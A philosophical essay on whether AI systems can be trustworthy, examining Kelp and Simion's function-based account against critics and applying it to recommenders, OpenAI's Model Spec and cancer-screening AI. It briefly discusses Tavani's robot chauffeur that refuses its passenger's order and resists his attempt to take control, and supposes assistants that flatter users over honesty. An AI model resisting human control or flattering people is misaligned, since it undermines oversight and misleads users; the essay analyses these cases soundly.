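Given this reply, the account can explain the properties on the policy lists only for systems that happen to need them to do their jobs. Kelp and Simion say that moral norms don't affect the recommender's trustworthiness, so a regulator who puts beneficence on a checklist for recommenders can't appeal to their account. They could say that the regulator is really writing rules for using AI and has given them a misleading name. That position is consistent, but it means that the account corrects the policy lists it was supposed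 to explain.

### Whose benefit?

Kelp and Simion could also have replied that the recommender's function may depend on whose benefit counts. An etiological function depends on a benefit. Hearts and knives benefit whoever has them, but the recommender benefits several different groups.

| Who has to benefit | What the recommender is for | Verdict if it hooks people on conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
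| The company | Keeping people watching | It works properly |
| Viewers | Finding videos that are good for them to watch | It malfunctions |
| Society at large | Spreading worthwhile material | It malfunctions |

Carter and Nyrup both assume that the company's benefit is enough, and Kelp and Simion accept this. If viewers had to benefit, the account would imply Carter's own judgement that the recommender is untrustworthy, without appealing to moral norms. Requiring viewers to benefit would also fit the knife case better, since the relevant benefit there is surely the knives' usefulness to their users, not the cutlers' profit.

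But the benefit has to explain why recommenders survive. Viewers would stop watching if they got nothing out of it, so the explanation probably includes enjoyment and convenience. It is harder to show that it includes being well informed, since someone who happily watches conspiracy videos all evening may be getting the benefit that keeps the system going. Benefit to society need not be part of the explanation either, because a system can stay in business for decades while being bad for almost everyone who doesn't use it.

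This repair also fails for credit scoring. Lenders use the system, while rejected applicants neither use it nor benefit from it, so a rule that users must benefit would not protect them. Perhaps the rule should instead require the system to benefit the people who have to trust it, but then the account would need a separate argument for why their interests determine the system's function, and this begins to look like a moral principle.

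### Obligations from social practices

Nyrup keeps the idea that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil obligations, but derives an AI's obligations from the norms that *should* govern its role in a social practice, allowing for the ways the AI changes that practice. A social practice, such as medical diagnosis, is roughly a learned pattern of behaviour through which people coordinate and hold each other to account. As a first approximation, the norms that should govern the AI's role are those that would best allow the practice to achieve its overall social function.

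Nyrup illustrates this with explanations in medicine. Part of the point of a diagnosis is to let patients make informed choices about their treatment and their lives. If doctors understand the case well enough to explain it, the AI doesn't have to. But if they rely on the AI so much that they lose this understanding, the practice no longer supports patients' choices, and the AI acquires an obligation to explain. Simion and Kelp had excused diagnostic AIs from explaining much to patients because patients would understand so little. Nyrup instead makes the obligation depend on what the rest of the hospital is doing, which seems right.

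Kelp and Simion object that this doesn't solve the recommender problem. They take the recommender's social function to be recommending watchable content, and it may do this perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories. Nyrup himself worries that some practices serve unjust ends, and suggests defining social practices as patterns that benefit everyone or that let people hold each other appropriately accountable. Kelp and Simion reply that people's use of the recommender might not be a social practice under this definition, in which case it would supply no norms for the recommender to break.

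Kelp and Simion's last objection is to the idea that AIs are subject to moral norms because they take part in social practices. Many other artefacts do too, some in roles that people used to have. Robots have replaced people on production lines, for example, and Kelp and Simion find it implausible that moral norms apply to those robots.

The objection about watchable content is too hasty, because Nyrup starts from the function of the practice, while Kelp and Simion give the function of the recommender. If the practice is finding out about the world, then a recommender that spreads falsehoods plays its role badly, however watchable the falsehoods are. A defender of the recommender will say that the practice is entertainment. Nyrup has no rule for deciding which practice is the relevant one, so his account has much the same problem with practices that Simion and Kelp's has with types of artefact.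 The case of the robots is also less awkward than it looks. It sounds odd to say that a welding robot is subject to morality, but not to say that it ought to stop when someone steps in front of it, and Kelp and Simion already talk about what a heart ought to do.

### A general-purpose assistant in 2026

The recommender has one narrow function. AI companies now sell assistants that write code, answer medical questions and carry out errands, and their function is much less obvious. But some developers publish what they intend their assistants to do, and on Simion and Kelp's account, design functions come from designers' intentions.

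OpenAI calls its Model Spec a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company revised it on 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the guidance now rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means the model is truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about, and minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

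If these are the designers' intentions, the assistant has obligations that the recommender lacks. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) also describes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". So an assistant that fed someone conspiracy theories to keep them chatting would fall short of its design. Carter's claim that ChatGPT favours fluency over accuracy doesn't fit OpenAI's current stated aims, whatever was true of the system in 2023.

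This also helps with the patient who asks a chatbot about a scan, because nobody has to settle whether reading scans is one of the chatbot's functions. A chatbot that can't read the scan meets its obligation to be truthful about its uncertainty by saying so, and breaches that obligation by making up a diagnosis.

Ohlhorst would add a third kind of function, the counterfactual function. A system has one if it is very well suited to a task, such as classifying minerals, even though nobody designed it for that task or thought of using it that way. Ohlhorst counts the ability as a virtue of the system. An assistant must have many counterfactual functions, but they should not give it obligations, since it may also be very well suited to writing fraudulent emails.

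In March, OpenAI said that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. Training can lag behind the document or teach behaviour that conflicts with it. The obligation account handles this well in principle, because a model can have an obligation and be only moderately disposed to fulfil it, like George with the school pickup. But the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of OpenAI's current models, and it isn't obvious that a model already in use has obligations from a document its designers wrote after training it.

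Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the values can also conflict. The Spec therefore contains a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. In OpenAI's March examples, the safety rule overrides a user's request for help with making a bomb, while a user's request to be insulted for fun generally overrides the default against abuse. In Kelp and Simion's terms, the φs have conditions built into them, so the assistant's obligation is to be polite unless the user wants something else.

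Beneficence may not be among these obligations. OpenAI said in March that benefiting humanity was the company's goal, but that it did not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. An assistant could then fulfil its design without doing anything for humanity at large. OpenAI has a sensible reason for this. If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. But even a developer with high-minded aims may then deliberately leave beneficence, one of the properties on the policy lists, out of the machine's functions.

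All of this concerns design, but Simion and Kelp let a system's history override its design. Suppose that people keep returning to assistants partly because assistants flatter them. Pleasing the user could then be an etiological function, and it would take priority over honesty where the two conflicted. The new Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, criticises models that optimise "for immediate approval", but under the override rule the designers' disapproval wouldn't be enough to rule out pleasing the user as a function. Kelp and Simion could avoid this result if flattery doesn't count as a benefit to the user, which gives them another reason to say whose benefit matters and what counts as a benefit.

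Newsroom America reports that "care" in the new Spec includes following relevant social and professional norms. This is close to Nyrup's proposal, except that the norms of tutoring or medicine would apply to the assistant because OpenAI chose to include them, whereas on Nyrup's view they would apply anyway. The difference matters when a developer changes its guidance. Mowshowitz regrets that the October update cut back guidance telling models to love humanity and be curious. If obligations came only from design, a model that had been falling short of that guidance would have become more trustworthy on the day OpenAI published the update, even though its behavior had not changed.

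## The self-driving car and the navigation device: can a machine betray us or owe us anything?

Carter and Nyrup disagree with Kelp and Simion about which machines are trustworthy, but accept that some could be. Other critics think machines can be reliable but not trustworthy, or that a machine's functions don't give it obligations.

Someone about to get into a self-driving car may want to know whether it is trustworthy. Simion and Kelp find goodwill and virtue accounts too human-centred to answer this, partly because, as Blackburn remarks, people often trust without knowing much about the other party's psychology. If trustworthiness required a particular psychology, they argue, trust in such cases would be misplaced, and it doesn't seem to be.

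This overlooks what people take for granted. Bus passengers know nothing about the driver's motives, but they probably assume she cares whether they live. If they found out that she didn't, some would get off, even if she had driven perfectly for years. A better argument would start from why goodwill matters. A driver who cares about her passengers stays careful when she is tired, late or sure nobody is watching. A car doesn't get tired or tempted, so it may not need goodwill to be just as dependable. Baier's defenders will reply that goodwill is more than a means to dependability. Charlie, who keeps John's secret only because of John's connections, would seem untrustworthy even if those connections were certain to last.

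### Only reliable?

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan 2020) argues that we can rely on AI but can't trust it. On what Ryan calls the rational account, trusting someone is just predicting that they will do something. AI can meet this standard, but Ryan thinks the account describes reliance, not trust. The affective account requires goodwill from the one we trust, which AI lacks because nothing matters to it. On the normative account, we expect the person we trust to do what they ought to do, and we can appropriately blame them if they don't. Ryan thinks AI fails here too, because it can't be morally responsible for what it does.

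Kelp and Simion's view concerns what a thing ought to do, like the normative account, but it doesn't require blame, so it doesn't fit any of these categories. A heart ought to beat at a certain rate, for example, but nobody blames a heart that doesn't. Ryan's argument therefore refutes their view only if an "ought" without blame isn't enough for trust.

Ryan tries to show that it is too little with examples of things that let people down: a computer that won't turn on, a lift that is out of order, and a dog that tears up the couch while its owner is at work. Disappointment makes sense in these cases, but betrayal doesn't. Ryan also discusses Johnny-Bot, Herman Tavani's imagined robot chauffeur. Tavani tells it to drive through a red light because his wife needs to get to hospital. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take control of the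 car. Tavani feels let down but thinks it would be unfair to say the robot betrayed him, since its software left it no choice. The lift is the better example, because it clearly ought to have worked, whereas Johnny-Bot was arguably doing its job.

Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy takes responsibility away from the people who make and use it. If a fault in a car's decision-making system causes a crash, the manufacturer shouldn't be able to blame the car's autonomy. Kelp and Simion can agree, since calling a bridge unsound doesn't excuse its engineers. But "the car failed to meet its obligations" sounds more like an excuse than "the car was faulty", so Ryan has a practical reason to want policymakers to write about "reliable AI" instead.

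### The argument from betrayal

In a response to Simion and Kelp, Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, argues that goodwill is necessary for trustworthiness. One of her objections to their account is that it implies that machines can betray us. Kelp and Simion reconstruct her reasoning roughly like this:

1. We can trust something only if it could betray us.
2. If something is trustworthy, it is permissible to trust it.
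3. If it is permissible to trust something, it is possible to trust it.
4. So a trustworthy AI could betray us.

Song thinks current AIs can't betray anyone and so can't be trustworthy, although a future AI with the right kind of agency and goodwill might be.

Kelp and Simion reject step 2 because a joker might spread misleading evidence against a perfectly trustworthy person, and then nobody would be permitted to trust that person. That is true, but it doesn't help them much, because Song needs only one trustworthy AI that someone may trust. Kelp and Simion want there to be many, since they say their account explains how trust in diagnostic AIs can be rational. In their 2023 paper, they even say that we should presumably trust someone to φ when they are trustworthy to φ.

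Their more interesting reply is that perhaps AIs *can* betray us. The co-workers of Hawley's colleague with the extra lunch can predict that he will bring sandwiches, but they lack a normative expectation, which is an expectation that someone will do something because a norm requires it. If betrayal differs from disappointment only in that it violates a normative expectation, then AIs can betray us, because their functions come with norms. A passenger can have a normative expectation that her car will take her to the hospital.

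But that can't be the whole difference, because a lift has a function as clearly as any AI does, and a lift that breaks down doesn't betray the people who have to take the stairs. An example from Choi suggests that the missing element is an obligation owed to someone. Suppose rich people ought to give money to the poor because it is the right thing to do, but poor people have no right to the money. If a rich man gives nothing, he does wrong, but it is inappropriate for the poor to feel betrayed, because he didn't owe the money *to them*. Choi uses this to argue that betrayal is a poor test of trustworthiness.

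The example also gives Kelp and Simion a simpler answer to Song. They could say that a lift ought to work but doesn't owe this to anyone. It could then be trustworthy on their definition without being able to betray us. They would have to give up step 1, but they have an argument against that step anyway.

That argument starts from trust in God, as in the official motto of the United States, "In God we trust". People can trust God while believing that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would never betray them, so trust doesn't seem to require a real risk of betrayal. The argument doesn't count against the weaker claim that feeling betrayed would be the right reaction if the trusted party did fail, since believers would have every right to feel betrayed if God broke a promise.

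Kelp and Simion also appeal to the way people talk. We say that we trust our own car because it is nearly new, well maintained and from a trustworthy brand, and that we don't trust the neighbour's old car, which hasn't passed a safety test in years. Anyone who thinks we can rely on cars but not trust them has to explain why we keep mistakenly talking this way. But people also say that they don't trust the weather, which is one of Kelp and Simion's own examples of something we merely rely on. The weather has no function and no obligations, so if ordinary talk settles what we can trust, it counts against their account too. The reasons for trusting the car are also partly about people, since a company is responsible for the brand and a mechanic does the maintenance.

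### Trusting the network

Song's own proposal concerns the network an AI belongs to, which includes its designers, the company that sells it, and legal and social institutions. She argues that we can and should trust this network if the AI is reliable and the parts capable of goodwill are trustworthy. Ryan similarly says that eBay's users rely on the website but trust the company. He insists that an algorithm doesn't become something we can trust by belonging to an organisation we trust. Song can agree, because on her view the AI only has to be reliable.

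Kelp and Simion object that if we can trust networks, then networks can betray us, which they find no more plausible than betrayal by an AI. This objection is unconvincing because patients can feel betrayed by a hospital, and a hospital contains people who have obligations to them.

Their other objection is more serious. A network can be racist or sexist even if everyone in it has goodwill and all its machines are reliable, and Song's account implies that we should trust it. For example, a cancer screening service might have an accurate detector and kind staff but open its clinics only in office hours, and so miss women who can't leave work. Kelp and Simion can object to Song telling us to trust an unjust network, since they advise caution with the video recommender, but not to her calling it trustworthy, since they call the recommender trustworthy even though it is unjust.

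Song has since reworked the account with two colleagues. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, divide the network into the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it, and the social and legal systems that deal with harm. Each part needs its own qualities, such as reliability in the technology, goodwill and transparency in the developers, and competence in the professionals. Their method ranks these qualities, with reliability first, and sets a threshold for each that depends on the context. If the network misses the threshold for a high-priority quality, it is untrustworthy, however good the rest of it is. Otherwise its trustworthiness is a sum:

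V = u₁(a₁) + u₂(a₂) + … + uₘ(aₘ)

Each a is the network's score from 0 to 1 for one quality, and each u turns that score into a value. For reliability they suggest squaring the score, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 lowers the value by about 0.09. For goodwill they suggest taking the square root, so the same fall lowers the value by less than 0.03.

They test the method on two imaginary breast cancer detection systems. One is 95% accurate, but its developers show no clear commitment to fairness or transparency, the doctors lack training, and there is no established legal framework for accountability. The other is less than 70% accurate and its doctors also lack training, but its developers are open about its limits and the law protects patients. Both count as untrustworthy, and the second is worse because it fails on reliability.

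Some readers will prefer the second system, and the paper's replies to them don't fit together well. Song and colleagues say that different parameters would rank it higher, that it might be untrustworthy but still permissible to use, and that under certain conditions it might be trustworthy. It is hard to see how new parameters would help, because the formula gives no score to a network that misses a high-priority threshold. The sum also puts accuracy and goodwill on a single scale, which is what they had criticised simple weighted sums for doing. The thresholds do improve on the 2023 version in one way, because an unjust network can fail if fairness has a high priority, even though everyone in it means well.

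Song and colleagues also argue that Western traditions have influenced philosophers to extend trust to machines. In Confucian thought, trustworthiness (*xin*) is a virtue that requires judgement. A person who has promised to help a friend, then learns that the friend has committed murder, should not help. Kelp and Simion could say that the obligation has lapsed, so withholding help is not untrustworthy. But someone still has to notice that it has lapsed, and a machine that simply carries out its function might not.

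### Do patients need to trust the AI?

Kelp and Simion think a theory of trustworthiness should allow AIs to be trustworthy now, not only if they one day have wills. They say that AIs are already much better than doctors at diagnosing some cancers, and that people's health will suffer if they don't trust these systems. Telling patients to rely on an AI without trusting it won't help, because they may refuse to rely on what they don't trust.

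This argument is weak as it stands. It would be convenient for parents if every babysitter were trustworthy, but that is no reason to adopt a theory on which they all are. Kelp and Simion could say instead that it is rational to follow an accurate AI's advice, and that a theory should explain why. But evidence of the AI's accuracy already explains why it is rational, whether we call the patient's attitude trust or reliance.

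A large trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden also suggests that patients can benefit from AI without having to trust it directly. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. According to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Doctors later found 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which showed that AI support was no worse. The medical reference service Epocrates reports that sensitivity (the share of cancers that screening caught) was 80.5% with AI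 and 73.8% without, while specificity (the share of healthy women screening correctly cleared) was 98.5% in both groups.

However, the trial tested radiologists using AI, not AI alone. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and it marked suspicious findings for them. A woman in the trial could benefit without having any opinion about the AI, as long as she trusted the screening programme, which fits Song's account rather well.

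*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that an AI reading scans by itself detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.54 for the first human reader, but would also have recalled more women for further tests (6.5% against 5.5%). This gives some support to Kelp and Simion's claim about accuracy. Health services are still testing how best to use these systems. England launched a trial in November that will involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

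Most patients will never read such studies, so it matters whether they may trust without evidence. Simion and Willard-Kyle argue that people often may, because when a norm obliges someone to φ, others are entitled by default to trust them to φ. For example, a driver may trust a stranger to stop at a red light without knowing anything about him. Contrary evidence defeats this entitlement. If the driver knows, or should know, that people in her city routinely ignore the rule to cross only at designated crossings, she may not trust pedestrians to follow it.

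This entitlement depends on people mostly complying with norms, which they do partly out of habit and partly because others honk or glare at them when they don't. Simion and Willard-Kyle also cite the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum such as $100, and neither player gets anything if the second rejects the split. A purely self-interested second player would accept $1, but real players tend to reject very unequal offers, and most proposers offer something closer to 60/40.

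Social pressure has no effect on a self-driving car, so it can't explain why we would be entitled to trust one. Kelp and Simion could appeal to etiological functions instead, since a type of machine that is still made because earlier ones worked will usually work. That may entitle us to step into a lift, but a new kind of AI has no such history. With a new AI, the social pressure falls on developers and hospitals, which can lose lawsuits and customers, so a patient's entitlement seems to depend on them. Even this may not be an entitlement to trust the machine. Simion and Willard-Kyle leave open whether someone whose confidence rests on the laws of nature, rather than on a norm, is entitled to trust or only to rely.

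### Where does the "ought" come from?

Choi's objections concern obligation itself. He compares two navigation devices, A and B, with equally strong dispositions to guide drivers. Only A has an obligation to do so. Choi thinks B is at least as trustworthy as A, and probably more so, because it guides drivers without having to.

Kelp and Simion responded to the case of the two nurseries by saying that apparent extras either make no difference to trustworthiness or are really obligations. They add that a nursery that gave children too many apples would no longer seem more trustworthy. But they can't say that device B has a hidden obligation, because navigating isn't one of its functions. They should say about B what they say about Ann's coffee, that it is reliable but neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. This seems acceptable, since we admire people who go beyond their duty partly because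 they sacrifice something to do it, and navigating involves no sacrifice for device B.

Choi's other case is harder to answer. A bioengineer creates a woman whose mind is set for life on navigating vehicles, and she has survived because she is good at it. She seems to have the same kinds of function as a GPS, but she has no obligation to navigate for anyone. If her functions don't oblige her to navigate, it isn't clear why a GPS's functions should.

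Kelp and Simion reply that having a function doesn't oblige a thing to fulfil it in all circumstances. A GPS ought to guide drivers when it is functioning normally in normal conditions. If nobody ever installs it, it isn't in normal conditions, and if someone installs it in a car that nobody uses, it isn't functioning. It violates no obligation in either case.

This explains when the obligation applies but not where it comes from. Suppose the engineered woman is in the passenger seat, awake and with a good map, but decides to look out of the window instead of navigating. A GPS that switched itself off in the same situation would be malfunctioning, but she has broken no obligation unless she had promised to help.

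Choi considers several other sources for the "ought" and rejects them all. A positive attitude towards navigating well would make it rational for a GPS to navigate, but not obligatory. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics require robots to protect their own existence, which a GPS might do by being useful. But this doesn't explain why a GPS ought to protect itself. If the answer is that it ought to benefit people because its programmers designed it to, the argument assumes what it was supposed to prove. Finally, Choi suggests that machines, like people, ought to exercise their core capacities to flourish. He thinks Simion and Kelp can't accept this because they deny that machines have virtues, although strictly they only say that trustworthiness shouldn't depend on virtues.

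Carter defends Simion and Kelp on this point. He imagines a critic who says that if goodwill is too human-centred to apply to machines, then so is obligation. Carter calls this uncharitable. Many human obligations do depend on our psychology, for example because we make agreements, but Simion and Kelp need only two claims: that AIs have functions and that functions generate norms. He thinks it would be costly to deny either. (Song and colleagues cite Carter as someone who doubts that AIs can have obligations, but he raises the objection only to dismiss it.)

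Carter is right that functions bring norms of some kind, since a GPS that directs drivers into a river isn't working as it should. But a norm can be either a standard for judging how well a thing works or a demand on someone to act. Carter's defence establishes a standard, but Choi is asking about a demand. Kelp and Simion's reply about the GPS refers to what "ought to be the case", which also sounds like a standard.

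If that is what they mean, the engineered woman is no longer a counterexample, because when she looks out of the window she falls short as a navigator but does nothing wrong. On this reading, though, "obligation" means much less for a machine than for George, who wrongs the parents if he leaves their children alone. A self-driving car that stops halfway to the hospital has failed to work as it should. If anyone has betrayed the passenger, it is the company that promised her the car would get her there.
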